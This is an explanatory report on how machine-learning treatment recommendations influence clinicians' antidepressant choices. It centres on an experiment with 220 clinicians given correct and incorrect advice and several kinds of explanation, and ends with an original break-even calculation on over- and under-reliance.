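# How machine-learning treatment recommendations influence clinicians' prescribing

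## Why antidepressants are hard to choose and what prediction tools offer

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician a prediction or suggestion about a particular patient, such as which drug to prescribe. Many of the newer tools use machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in data from past patients and applies them to new ones. The clinician signs the prescription and is free to ignore the suggestion. This arrangement, in which a person checks an AI system's output and can reject it before it takes effect, is usually called human oversight. It protects patients only to the extent that clinicians accept good suggestions and reject bad ones.

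Depression is a useful condition for studying whether machine-learning recommendations influence prescribing. Dozens of drugs treat it, and nobody can reliably predict which one will suit a given patient.

### The choice of drug

Major depressive disorder, commonly called depression, involves persistent low mood or a loss of interest and pleasure. It often affects sleep, appetite, energy and concentration, and some patients think about death or suicide. According to the World Health Organization (WHO), symptoms of a depressive episode last most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. The WHO estimates that 332 million people had depression in 2021.

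Structured psychotherapy and medication work about equally well in the short term. A clinician who decides on medication then has to pick a drug. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* (Lam, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024), a widely used guideline, lists 31 antidepressants and classes 17 of them as first-line. First-line drugs have solid evidence of safety and efficacy from placebo-controlled trials. Clinicians should generally consider them first and can start with any of the 17. Eight antidepressants have evidence of a better response than their competitors, but the advantage is only 5 to 10 percentage points.

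Because antidepressants differ so little in efficacy, clinicians choose among them mainly on other grounds. The most commonly prescribed class, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), often causes stomach and sexual problems, while the older tricyclic drugs cause dry mouth and constipation. Some antidepressants are sedating, which may help a patient who cannot sleep. Fluoxetine and paroxetine can raise the blood levels of certain other medicines. Duloxetine and related drugs seem to work better than SSRIs for patients who also have a pain condition, but Lam and colleagues found no evidence that any particular drug works better for depression with marked anxiety.

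These averages can hide differences between patients. Two drugs might each help half of the people who take them, but not the same half, so it would be very useful to predict who will respond to which drug. One approach is to test for genes that affect how the body processes these drugs. In trials, response rates were 4.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher with these tests than with usual care. But most of the trials lacked blinding, so expectations could have shaped the results, and Lam and colleagues consider the gain too small and inconsistent to justify waiting for lab results. They also advise against routine use of blood markers and brain-wave recordings.

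Clinicians therefore rely on trial and error. They prescribe a drug, check after two to four weeks whether symptoms have begun to ease, and consider a higher dose or a different drug if they have not. The goal is remission, when symptoms have almost gone. Researchers usually define it as a score below a cut-off on a standard rating scale. According to Lam and colleagues, about a third of patients reach remission on the first drug, as do about a quarter of those who then try a second. Roughly half are still not in remission after two attempts.

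Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, cite the usual figure that a third of patients do not reach remission after up to four drugs. The figure comes from STAR*D, a North American trial that offered 4,041 patients up to four treatments in turn, and it is probably optimistic. The trial's investigators calculated a 67% remission rate by assuming that patients who dropped out would have done as well as those who stayed. Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, reanalysed the data using the rating scale specified in the trial's protocol and found a rate of 35%. The investigators reject the reanalysis, objecting that it left out more than 900 patients. The true rate may well lie between the two.

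According to the Health Care Cost Institute's *Primary care providers prescribe the majority of antidepressants and anxiolytics*, family doctors and other primary care clinicians, rather than psychiatrists, write most of the antidepressant prescriptions for Americans with insurance through an employer. Jacobs, He and colleagues note in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* that US primary care appointments average only 20 minutes and that training in antidepressants varies widely. The primary care clinicians they interviewed often knew little about antidepressants other than SSRIs. Clinicians with such limited knowledge have the most to gain from a tool that recommends well, but they are probably also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

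### From patient data to a ranked list

A prediction tool is meant to replace some of the guessing with an estimate. To build one, developers need a description of each past patient before treatment, the drug the patient took, and a record of how the patient fared. They also have to choose an outcome for the model to predict.

Hospital records cover many patients but seldom state clearly whether a patient's depression lifted, so researchers who use them predict outcomes that can be inferred from prescriptions and visits. *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability* (Hughes, Pradier and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 81,630 adults from two New England hospital networks and counted a treatment as stable if the clinician continued the same prescription for at least 90 days. *Predicting treatment dropout after antidepressant initiation* (Pradier, McCoy and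 colleagues, 2020) predicted early dropout, defined as less than 90 days of medication and no later psychiatric care on record. The patient did not return after nearly 24% of the 70,121 medication changes in its data, with rates ranging from 21% for venlafaxine to 28% for paroxetine. Both outcomes are only rough measures of benefit, since a patient may stay for months on a drug that does little, or stop taking one because the depression has passed.

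Clinical trials include fewer patients than medical records do, but they measure symptoms directly, so a model can predict remission itself. Trials that assign drugs at random also avoid a bias in records from ordinary practice, where a drug that clinicians tend to give to their sickest patients will look worse than it is.

The developers then train the model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers until the function's predictions fit the outcomes of past patients reasonably well. The developers set aside some patients' data during tuning and use it afterwards to check the predictions. For a new patient, the software takes in the same kind of information, computes an estimate for each drug and ranks the drugs by those estimates. It recommends the top-ranked drug.

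Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) describe one such model in *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*. They pooled data on 9,042 patients with at least moderate depression from 22 studies. The model uses 25 facts about a patient, including age, sex, suicidal thoughts, guilt, appetite and three kinds of insomnia, to estimate the probability of remission on each of ten treatments (eight single drugs and two combinations). The clinician sees an ordered list with a probability for each treatment, alongside the patient's average across all ten and, for comparison, the 43% remission rate in the pooled data. Most of the developers worked for or held shares in Aifred Health, the Montreal company behind the software, which was later tested in a clinical trial called AID-ME.

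When tested on 875 patients whom the developers had held back, the model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.65. This means that if one patient who reached remission and one who did not were picked at random, the model would give the higher probability of remission to the one who did about 65% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a perfect ordering would score 1.

Its accuracy was modest too. If a probability of 50% or more counts as a prediction of remission, the model was correct for about 60% of patients. Predicting that nobody would remit would have been correct for about 57%, the share who did not remit. The model did better on calibration. Across groups of patients, the predicted remission rates differed from the actual ones by about 3 percentage points on average. A clinician can therefore expect roughly 45 of every 100 patients with a predicted probability of 45% to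 remit, but it is difficult to know which ones.

Clinicians most want to know whether the top drug on the list is the best one for their patient, and none of these figures measures that. Ranking drugs means comparing how the same person would do on each one, but an AUC compares different people. The data cannot show the comparison directly, since nobody takes all ten treatments from the same starting point. Benrimoh and colleagues approached the question indirectly. In the data used to build their model, about 55% of patients who happened to have taken the treatment it ranked first reached remission, compared with 43% overall.

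The projected gain is encouraging, but the model's developers name escitalopram as a main driver of it. Escitalopram had the highest remission rate in the data, and the model ranked it first more often than any other treatment. Simply starting everyone on escitalopram might capture much of the same benefit. Its lead may also partly reflect which trials tested it, because random assignment balances patients within a trial but not across the 22 studies. Below first place, the order of the drugs varied considerably from patient to patient.

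Hughes and colleagues tested personalised ranking more directly and found little support for it. They trained a general model to predict whether a patient would settle on any antidepressant, and separate models for each of 11 drugs. The general model had an AUC of 0.66, and the drug-specific models averaged 0.65. Hospital records seem to contain some information about who will do well, but much less about which drug they will do well on. Pradier and colleagues, whose dropout models for nine drugs had an average AUC of 0.69, acknowledge that part of their result may also reflect a patient's general risk of dropping out. A tool can therefore have a respectable AUC but be little help in choosing between drugs.

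### What the clinician has to do with the list

There is a decent argument that an imperfect tool can still be useful to a clinician. Benrimoh and colleagues' model draws on data from thousands of patients, far more than any clinician can remember in detail. But its 25 inputs leave out things the clinician knows, such as the patient's other medicines, which antidepressants have already failed, and how the patient feels about gaining weight. Clinician and model should therefore each make up for some of the other's mistakes. According to Jacobs and colleagues, machine-learning researchers commonly assume that a clinician with a tool will do better than either the clinician or the tool alone.

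Clinicians using a prediction tool can do better than either they or the tool would alone only if they are more likely to accept its recommendations when these improve on their own choices. Clinicians who accept every recommendation will do exactly as well as the tool, those who ignore them all gain nothing from it, and those who accept some at random will do somewhere in between.

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation. For example, a clinician might prescribe paroxetine because it tops the list, even though it will raise the patient's other medicine to a harmful level. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a recommendation that is right and better than the clinician's own choice, perhaps out of attachment to a familiar SSRI.

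Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the available evidence warrants. It is an obvious cause of over-reliance, but clinicians can also over-rely on a tool without being biased. A clinician who sensibly trusts a tool with a strong record will sometimes accept a wrong recommendation when nobody could have spotted the error. Training might reduce automation bias, but it cannot help a clinician see a mistake that the available information does not reveal.

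Benrimoh and colleagues restricted their list to commonly used first-line treatments, so that a patient who gets a wrong recommendation still gets a drug with good evidence behind it. This is a reasonable precaution, but a patient given a poor first choice still loses weeks, and a drug that is safe for most people can be unsuitable for someone with a condition such as high blood pressure.

Developers also attach explanations to recommendations, partly to help clinicians judge when to trust them. A feature-based explanation lists the patient characteristics that contributed most to the model's output. Benrimoh and colleagues' software shows five for each treatment. In one example, stomach and bowel symptoms topped the list for escitalopram, which makes clinical sense because patients tolerate that drug comparatively well. A heuristic-based explanation gives prescribing rules of thumb relevant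 to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for insomnia.

Seeing the reason for a recommendation can, in principle, help a clinician reject one that is based on a foolish reason, but a plausible reason can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Jacobs and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations raised people's trust in a system and sometimes led them to over-rely on it. They tested both the explanations and the assumption about teamwork with 220 US clinicians, who chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients.

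## The antidepressant experiment: correct advice, incorrect advice and explanations

Jacobs and colleagues ran their experiment online over two days in August 2019. Clinicians read vignettes, which were short descriptions of hypothetical patients with depression, and chose an antidepressant for each patient. Some vignettes came with a recommendation, and some of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. This let the researchers compare the same clinicians' choices with no advice, correct advice and incorrect advice.

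### Participants and design

The researchers advertised on social media, including a Facebook page for continuing medical education, and asked participants to pass the invitation on. Each participant received a $20 gift card. The researchers excluded 20 of the 240 people who finished, mostly for working outside the United States or having prescribed antidepressants for less than a year. The remaining 220 included 195 psychiatrists (89%), 18 people who worked in primary care and 7 with other specialties. The typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for ten years.

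Each of the five vignettes gave the patient's name, age and employment status, how long the symptoms had lasted, and one SSRI that had already failed. Each also included one reason to avoid certain drugs and one similar-looking detail that had no bearing on the choice.

Every clinician worked through 17 scenarios in random order. Five scenarios, one for each vignette, showed no recommendation, and the choices made in these form the baseline. The other 12 showed a recommendation, which was correct in eight and incorrect in four. Because the same five patients appeared repeatedly, the researchers changed their names and ages each time.

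The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than generating them with a model, which let them decide when the "tool" would be wrong. Five academic psychopharmacologists (specialists in psychiatric drugs), with an average of 26 years in practice, rated 24 antidepressants for each vignette as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and the researchers used the most common rating for each drug. Correct recommendations were drugs rated 1, and incorrect ones were drugs rated 0. The clinicians' choices were scored with the same ratings, so the average over many decisions is an accuracy score between 0 and 1. This score measures agreement with the panel, whose ratings could be wrong.

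The screen listed five drugs, with the recommended one at the top. For each drug, it showed the predicted chance that the patient would stay on it for at least three months and the predicted risk of dropping out. The researchers modelled these figures on their group's earlier work with hospital records. In the correct condition, the panel considered all five drugs reasonable. In the incorrect condition, the researchers changed only the first drug, so four reasonable options remained below it.

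Clinicians could not use the figures to spot a mistake. The top drug always had a 70 to 80% chance of continued use and a dropout risk of 1 to 11%, whether it was a good or terrible choice. Clinicians also could not rely on the tool's track record, because the researchers attributed each recommendation to a different machine-learning model. They had to compare the drug with the patient's history to catch an error.

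### A wrong recommendation: venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease

One of the five patients had hypertensive heart disease, heart damage caused by long-standing high blood pressure. In the incorrect-advice condition, venlafaxine was first on this patient's list.

Venlafaxine has some merit for this patient, whom an SSRI had already failed to help. It is a serotonin–norepinephrine reuptake inhibitor (SNRI), so it acts on a second chemical messenger as well as the one SSRIs target. According to The Mental Elf's *Weighing the risks* (2025), a summary of research for clinicians, guidelines usually reserve drugs like venlafaxine for patients whom other antidepressants have not helped.

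The problem is venlafaxine's effect on the circulation. In an analysis of 168 trials with 58,534 participants, summarised by The Mental Elf, venlafaxine raised blood pressure, heart rate and cholesterol. The review *Antidepressant Drugs Effects on Blood Pressure* also links SNRIs, particularly venlafaxine, to a greater risk of high blood pressure, and identifies SSRIs as the safest class for patients with heart disease.

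A clinician focused mainly on the failed SSRI could easily find the recommendation sensible, but prescribing venlafaxine scored 0. A clinician who kept the heart disease in mind would skip venlafaxine and could still pick a reasonable drug from further down the list.

Not every specialist would call venlafaxine a blunder for this patient; Jacobs and colleagues themselves describe it as a "less-preferred" option. *Developing practical recommendations for drug-disease interactions in patients with hypertension* (Özokcu, Diesveld and colleagues, 2024) reports how a Dutch expert panel decided which drugs prescribing software should flag for people with high blood pressure. The panel looked for a rise of about 10 points in the upper reading and 5 in the lower, and it did not flag antidepressants. This is weak evidence in venlafaxine's favour, because the panel's figures were for tricyclics and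 SSRIs and its patients did not necessarily have heart disease. But it suggests that some of the experiment's "incorrect" recommendations were debatable, which makes them more like the mistakes a real tool would make.

### Accuracy with and without recommendations

At baseline, clinicians had an average accuracy score of 0.357. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data, was 0.333 to 0.381.

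With correct recommendations, the average was 0.384 (0.365 to 0.403), slightly higher than baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant. With incorrect recommendations, it fell to 0.299 (0.275 to 0.322), which was significantly lower than baseline.

Across the 12 scenarios with a recommendation, the average was 0.356 (0.340 to 0.371), almost exactly the same as with no recommendation. The average would have been different if the researchers had included more or fewer incorrect recommendations.

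The simulated tool alone would have scored 0.667, because eight of its 12 recommendations were worth 1 and four were worth 0. A clinician who accepted every recommendation without reading the vignettes would have scored nearly twice as much as the participants. In this experiment, clinicians with the tool did no better than clinicians alone and much worse than the tool alone, contrary to the common assumption that the combination will outperform both.

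The main reason is that clinicians mostly did not follow correct advice. Accepting a correct recommendation earned a score of 1, so an average score of 0.384 means they accepted it at most 38% of the time. Some of those who accepted it would have chosen that drug anyway. The scoring also implies that at least 23% of the choices made with correct advice were drugs the panel rated 0, even though five reasonable drugs were on the screen.

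Incorrect advice had a larger effect than correct advice, which is odd because a clinician with the average baseline score of 0.357 would gain more by switching to a drug that scores 1 than they would lose by switching to one that scores 0. If the clinicians who switched had average baseline scores, correct recommendations changed only about 4% of decisions and incorrect ones about 16%. These are rough estimates, and the 4% could well be zero.

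One possible explanation is that clinicians who accept good advice were often already leaning towards the right drug, so their agreement doesn't raise the score. Few clinicians would choose a bad drug on their own, so accepting bad advice usually changes their decision. If so, the tool would do more harm with its errors than good with its correct suggestions, even if clinicians were equally willing to accept both.

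The experiment is informative about what clinicians would do with a good tool, but it is not evidence that real tools choose antidepressants better than psychiatrists do. The researchers chose the score of 0.667 for their imaginary tool, and the weak results of Hughes and colleagues' drug-specific models suggest that a real one might be much less useful.

In a first analysis published two years earlier, *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), the team scored the same 220 clinicians' choices from 0 to 3 (worst, poor, reasonable, best). The average scores were 1.573 with incorrect recommendations, 1.691 with none and 1.754 with correct ones. The order was the same as in the later analysis, and again only the fall with incorrect advice was significant compared with no advice.

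This shows that the main result doesn't depend on the three-point scale, though it isn't a replication because the data are the same. The choice of scale does greatly affect how competent the clinicians look. A baseline of 1.691 out of 3 is 56% of the maximum and closer to "reasonable" than to "poor", while 0.357 out of 1 looks much worse, probably because the later scale gave no credit for drugs that the earlier one had counted as poor but not the worst. The differences between conditions are safer to rely on than the absolute scores.

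### Four kinds of explanation

The 12 recommendations also differed in their explanations. Some came with no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, a single line stating that the recommendations were based on the patient's ICD-9 codes, which are standard codes for recording diagnoses. This line sounds like a reason but does not explain why the tool picked that drug.

A placebo explanation is a useful control because people sometimes respond to being given a reason, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, describe a well-known experiment in which a stranger asked to go first at a library copy machine. 60% of people agreed when the stranger gave no reason, 94% when the stranger claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the stranger gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

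Eiband and colleagues then tried something similar with 30 people and a mock nutrition app. They planned meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who saw an empty explanation and four of the ten who saw a real one. The groups were tiny, but the result illustrates why researchers need a placebo condition. Without one, they cannot tell whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence.

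The other two kinds of explanation had real content. The feature-based explanation highlighted four parts of the patient's medical history. The heuristic-based explanation drew on prescribing rules that two psychopharmacologists had compiled, including reasons to use drugs and reasons to avoid them.

The table gives the average accuracy score for each combination, with 95% confidence intervals. The baseline score for comparison is 0.357 (0.333 to 0.381).

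| Explanation | With a correct recommendation | With an incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 (0.355 to 0.433) | 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) |
| Placebo | 0.357 (0.318 to 0.397) | 0.311 (0.262 to 0.359) |
| Feature-based | 0.397 (0.356 to 0.437) | 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 (0.352 to 0.428) | 0.327 (0.277 to 0.376) |

When the recommendations were correct, Jacobs and colleagues found no effect of explanation type. Clinicians who saw four relevant features or a set of expert rules did about as well as those who saw only the name of the drug. There was also no sign of a copy-machine effect, in which an empty reason makes advice more persuasive. That effect should have raised scores with correct recommendations and lowered them with incorrect ones, but the placebo scores moved slightly in the opposite direction in both cases.

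With incorrect recommendations, all four averages were below baseline. Only the drop with feature-based explanations, to 0.262, was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The experiment does not establish that feature-based explanations made wrong advice more harmful, although Jacobs and colleagues lean towards that view when they write that explanations "can exacerbate issues of overreliance". Comparing wrong advice that had an explanation with baseline mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of the explanation. To isolate the explanation's effect, wrong advice with a feature-based explanation (0.262) has to be compared with wrong advice alone (0.298), and the researchers did not find a significant difference between the two. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that feature-based explanations could have lowered the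 score by as much as 0.10 or raised it by as much as 0.03.

The researchers also ran an overall test, which did find an effect of explanation type when the advice was wrong. However, that test included the baseline as one of its groups, so it could give a positive result even if wrong advice did equal damage with every kind of explanation.

The data support the more modest conclusion that the explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from bad advice. Heuristic-based explanations had the highest score of the four, and the interval around that score includes the baseline, so a larger experiment might still find that prescribing rules help somewhat.

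Jacobs and colleagues suggest that feature-based explanations did worst because they were simpler than the rules, since people tend to find simple explanations more believable. That may be right, but the placebo was even simpler and scored higher. A different problem is that a list of contributing features shows only what a model used. If a model didn't take heart disease into account, a clinician has to notice that it is missing from the list.

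The antidepressant data do not show that explanations led people to accept incorrect advice more often than they would have without explanations, though other researchers sometimes cite the experiment for that claim. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and listed this one among three that found such an effect. Of the 13 studies in the review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse.

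The weaker conclusion is consistent with later research. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure found that a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and that the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from the clinical literature that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

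### Confidence and perceived usefulness

After each choice, clinicians rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.67 with no recommendation, 3.65 with a correct one and 3.62 with an incorrect one. These differences were not significant, even though incorrect recommendations made the choices worse.

Jacobs and colleagues take this as a sign that participants struggled to judge their own performance. The averages do not quite prove that, because they would not show whether clinicians felt surer about good choices than about bad ones within each condition, as they might have. The averages do show that low confidence would have been a poor indicator of bad advice.

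Clinicians also rated how much each recommendation had helped them. Correct ones averaged 3.52 out of 5 and incorrect ones 3.40, a small but significant difference, so some participants had apparently noticed a problem. The type of explanation had no significant effect on these ratings, but for incorrect recommendations, feature-based explanations had both the lowest accuracy score and the highest usefulness rating (3.48). A hospital that chose between displays based on how helpful its doctors found them could easily pick the wrong one.

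In their 2019 report, Jacobs and colleagues noted that even advice clinicians considered less helpful could influence their decisions. They doubted that displaying a tool's limitations would be enough. They suggested adding "design friction", small obstacles that make people slow down and think, but acknowledged that clinicians are often short of time.

### The familiarity result

Surprisingly, clinicians who described themselves as not at all familiar with machine learning made choices that matched the recommendation 34% of the time, compared with only 5% for those who described themselves as extremely familiar with it.

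The clinicians most familiar with machine learning almost never took the recommendations, but they tended to rate them as more useful (a correlation of 0.317, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They were also slightly more confident in their choices (0.129) and slightly less accurate (−0.188). Scepticism about machine learning does not easily explain this pattern, because sceptics would be unlikely to rate the advice as useful. Jacobs and colleagues do not offer an explanation, but call for more research into how experience with machine learning affects trust.

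These clinicians might have ignored the top drug on the list but found the other four helpful. If so, they would have had to actively avoid the top drug, because someone picking from the five at random would choose it 20% of the time. That would be strange, since the top drug was usually the best one.

Some participants may not have answered seriously. A person who picked at random from the 24 rated antidepressants would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, very close to 5%. Someone who clicked through without reading and ticked high values on every scale would appear very familiar with machine learning, confident and impressed by the tool, but would choose drugs badly. In 2019, a surprising 96 of the 220 participants (44%) reported being very or extremely familiar with machine learning.

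This is speculation, and the published results cannot settle it. But the way the researchers recruited people makes it worth taking seriously.

### Recruitment and the sample

The researchers recruited participants through social media, paid them, and relied on self-reported specialty and experience. This is a convenient way to reach busy clinicians, but it also attracts people who want the payment. *Threats of Bots and Other Bad Actors to Data Quality* describes a health study that recruited through social media and received many fraudulent and low-quality responses. Hundreds of respondents got past checks meant to stop them.

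*Evaluating the Problem of Fraudulent Participants in Health Care Research* reports a survey of 37 health researchers who had suspected fraud in their own studies. Of these, 26 had recruited on Facebook and 31 had mentioned an incentive when recruiting. These figures don't show how common fraud is, because the survey covered only people who had suspected it. In *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research*, Gray, Higgins and colleagues (2026) consider imposters the most notable risk of recruiting online.

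If some participants in the antidepressant experiment answered carelessly, their answers would probably be about equally bad with correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice, which would make the conditions look more alike. Clinicians who answered carefully would have responded more strongly to the recommendations than the averages suggest. The harm from incorrect advice would still be real and probably larger than reported, but the lack of benefit from correct advice would be much less certain.

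Nearly nine in ten participants were psychiatrists. The 18 from primary care, where much of the prescribing happens, are too few to show whether primary care clinicians react differently.

### Repeated patients and small effects

The experiment also used only five vignettes for its 17 scenarios, so each patient appeared more than three times on average. An attentive psychiatrist could recognise a case despite the new name and age, and a clinician who had already settled on a drug might choose it again, whatever the tool recommended.

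The random order could also have contaminated the baseline. A clinician might see a recommendation for the patient with heart disease and later meet the same patient with no recommendation on the screen, so the second choice would not be entirely unaided. The researchers adjusted their analysis for the vignette and the order of display, but this cannot fully remove the effect of memory. Like careless answers, memory would probably make the conditions look more similar than they should. With so few patients, it is also difficult to know how far the results would apply to other cases.

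The measured effects are small. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, and a value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The difference between incorrect advice and no advice was 0.16, and the difference between incorrect and correct advice was 0.24. The harm from incorrect advice is equivalent to about six in every 100 decisions moving from a best-rated drug to a drug rated 0. That would matter across millions of patients, but it does not suggest that clinicians were letting the tool decide for them.

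The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 or more on this scale, which corresponds to about 0.07 points of accuracy. The observed gain from correct advice was 0.027. A true gain of twice that size would still fit the data, so the result does not prove that good recommendations are useless.

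Jacobs and colleagues mention several other limitations. The patients were hypothetical, and the clinicians could not prescribe psychotherapy or a combination of drugs. All five experts on the panel came from the north-eastern United States. The tool also did not show a confidence level for its recommendations, which might have helped clinicians decide when to follow them.

### Would clinicians learn when to trust a tool?

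The researchers attributed every recommendation to a different model, which prevented participants from learning how reliable the tool was. This made the experiment cleaner but less realistic. A psychiatrist who used one tool for a year would see some of its recommendations succeed and others fail, and might learn how much to trust it. Jackson and colleagues found that none of the 45 studies in their review had given clinicians feedback on performance.

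A more recent experiment did show clinicians the results of their decisions, but they learned little from them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, and found out immediately whether each patient had recovered. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

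They gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label but only 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 70 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct answer was 0. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "high" group and 47 for the "low" group.

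The physicians' belief in the labels added to the difficulty because it affected which outcomes they saw. They treated most of the "high" patients, so they saw many recoveries after treatment and few untreated patients to compare them with. Something similar could happen with a real antidepressant tool, because a psychiatrist who always prescribes the top-ranked drug never finds out how the patient would have done on the second.

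Vinas and colleagues caution that their task was artificial. The disease was invented and the physicians had no medical history, so following the labels was arguably a sensible way to start. This may also explain why these physicians deferred to the AI so readily, while the clinicians choosing antidepressants mostly made their own choices. The psychiatrists had years of experience with the listed drugs and their own opinions about them.

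## When imperfect advice helps on balance: a worked calculation

A tool that is sometimes wrong can still help overall. Whether it does depends on how often it is right, how much clinicians gain from its correct recommendations and how much they lose from its incorrect ones. The antidepressant experiment provides all three numbers, and combining them shows why the effects of correct and incorrect advice cancelled out. This calculation is original to this report and uses the averages published by Jacobs and colleagues.

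### The break-even point

Suppose a tool is right with probability *p*. Correct advice raises the average accuracy score by *g* compared with no advice, and incorrect advice lowers it by *h*. Over many decisions, the average score changes by:

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*

The tool breaks even when the gains equal the losses, so that *pg* = (1 − *p*)*h*. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

A tool that is right more often than this improves decisions on balance, and one that is right less often makes them worse.

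In the experiment, clinicians scored 0.357 with no advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with incorrect advice. Correct advice therefore raised the score by 0.027 (*g*) and incorrect advice lowered it by 0.058 (*h*), so the break-even point is 0.058 / 0.085, or about 68%. The simulated tool was right in eight of 12 scenarios, or 67%, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

As a check, two-thirds of 0.027 is 0.018 and one-third of 0.058 is 0.019. The net change is −0.001, which takes the baseline from 0.357 to 0.356, the average that Jacobs and colleagues observed. This confirms only the arithmetic, because the observed average combines the same correct and incorrect scenarios in the same proportions. The formula is more useful for estimating the effects of other tools. If *g* and *h* stayed the same, a tool that was right 90% of the time would raise the average by about 0.019,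 and one that was right half the time would lower it by about 0.016.

The 68% figure is imprecise. A gain twice as large would also fit the data and would lower the break-even point to about 52%. A gain of zero would fit too, in which case no tool could be accurate enough to help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70 to 75% from earlier research on automated aids, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. The similarity to 68% is probably a coincidence, since *g* and *h* will differ from task to task.

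### A tool can be better than its users and still make them worse

A tool that was right half the time would score 0.5 on its own, above the clinicians' 0.357, but the formula predicts that clinicians using it would fall to about 0.34. The formula also predicts that any tool that is right between 36% and 68% of the time would outperform the clinicians but make their decisions worse.

If clinicians accepted every recommendation, correct advice would raise their score from 0.357 to 1 and incorrect advice would lower it to 0. The break-even point would be 0.357, so any tool better than the clinicians would help them. If they instead accepted one recommendation in ten at random, the gain and the loss would both be a tenth as large, and the break-even point would stay the same.

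The break-even point therefore depends on the ratio of *h* to *g*, not on how heavily clinicians rely on the tool overall. It rose to 68% in the experiment because wrong advice changed scores more than right advice did.

### Break-even points for each explanation

The same calculation works for each type of explanation, with the baseline of 0.357 throughout.

| Explanation | Gain from correct advice (*g*) | Loss from incorrect advice (*h*) | Break-even point |
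|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.059 | 61% |
| Placebo | 0.000 | 0.046 | Never helps |
| Feature-based | 0.040 | 0.095 | 70% |
| Heuristic-based | 0.033 | 0.030 | 48% |

The data are too thin to conclude that a hospital with a mediocre tool should display prescribing rules rather than contributing features. All four gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so any of the four true break-even points could be 100%. With heuristic-based explanations, the loss is also indistinguishable from zero, so the true break-even point could be almost anywhere. These numbers illustrate how the display could matter as much as the model behind it, but they don't establish which display is best.

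### What a perfect tool would add

If the tool were never wrong, *p* would be 1 and the average would rise by *g*, from 0.357 to 0.384. That gain is tiny, given that clinicians who always followed the tool would score 1.

An ideal user would accept every correct recommendation from the simulated tool and use their own judgement whenever it was wrong. Two-thirds of their decisions would score 1 and the rest would average 0.357, giving an overall score of 0.786. The real clinicians scored 0.430 less. Under-reliance accounts for 0.411 of that gap and over-reliance for only 0.019.

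This standard requires spotting every error, which no real clinician could do. The gap is also large partly because the researchers chose to simulate a tool far more accurate than the participants. Ignoring a tool with only a slight advantage would matter much less. Some of the apparent under-reliance may be careless answering, but over-reliance would still have to be many times larger to match it.

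Radiologists have also given AI advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which an AI model outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy. Because of this underweighting, they did no better on average when they saw the model's output. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them 1.7% of the times they had started with the right answer. Both rates are low, but under-reliance was again the more common error.

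### Measuring how far advice moves a decision

When a decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance directly by recording it before and after the person sees the advice. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person moves:

(final decision − initial decision) / (advice − initial decision)

Say a doctor plans to give a patient 100 ml of fluid an hour, the tool suggests 180 ml, and the doctor settles on 120 ml. The doctor moved 20 ml of a possible 80 ml, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Ignoring the tool would give 0 and adopting its dose would give 1. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used this formula for doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure.

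A high weight is not always good. If the advised 180 ml would harm the patient, the best weight is 0. If the adviser is about as accurate as the person and makes different mistakes, a weight of 0.5 tends to work well, and a more accurate adviser should get more.

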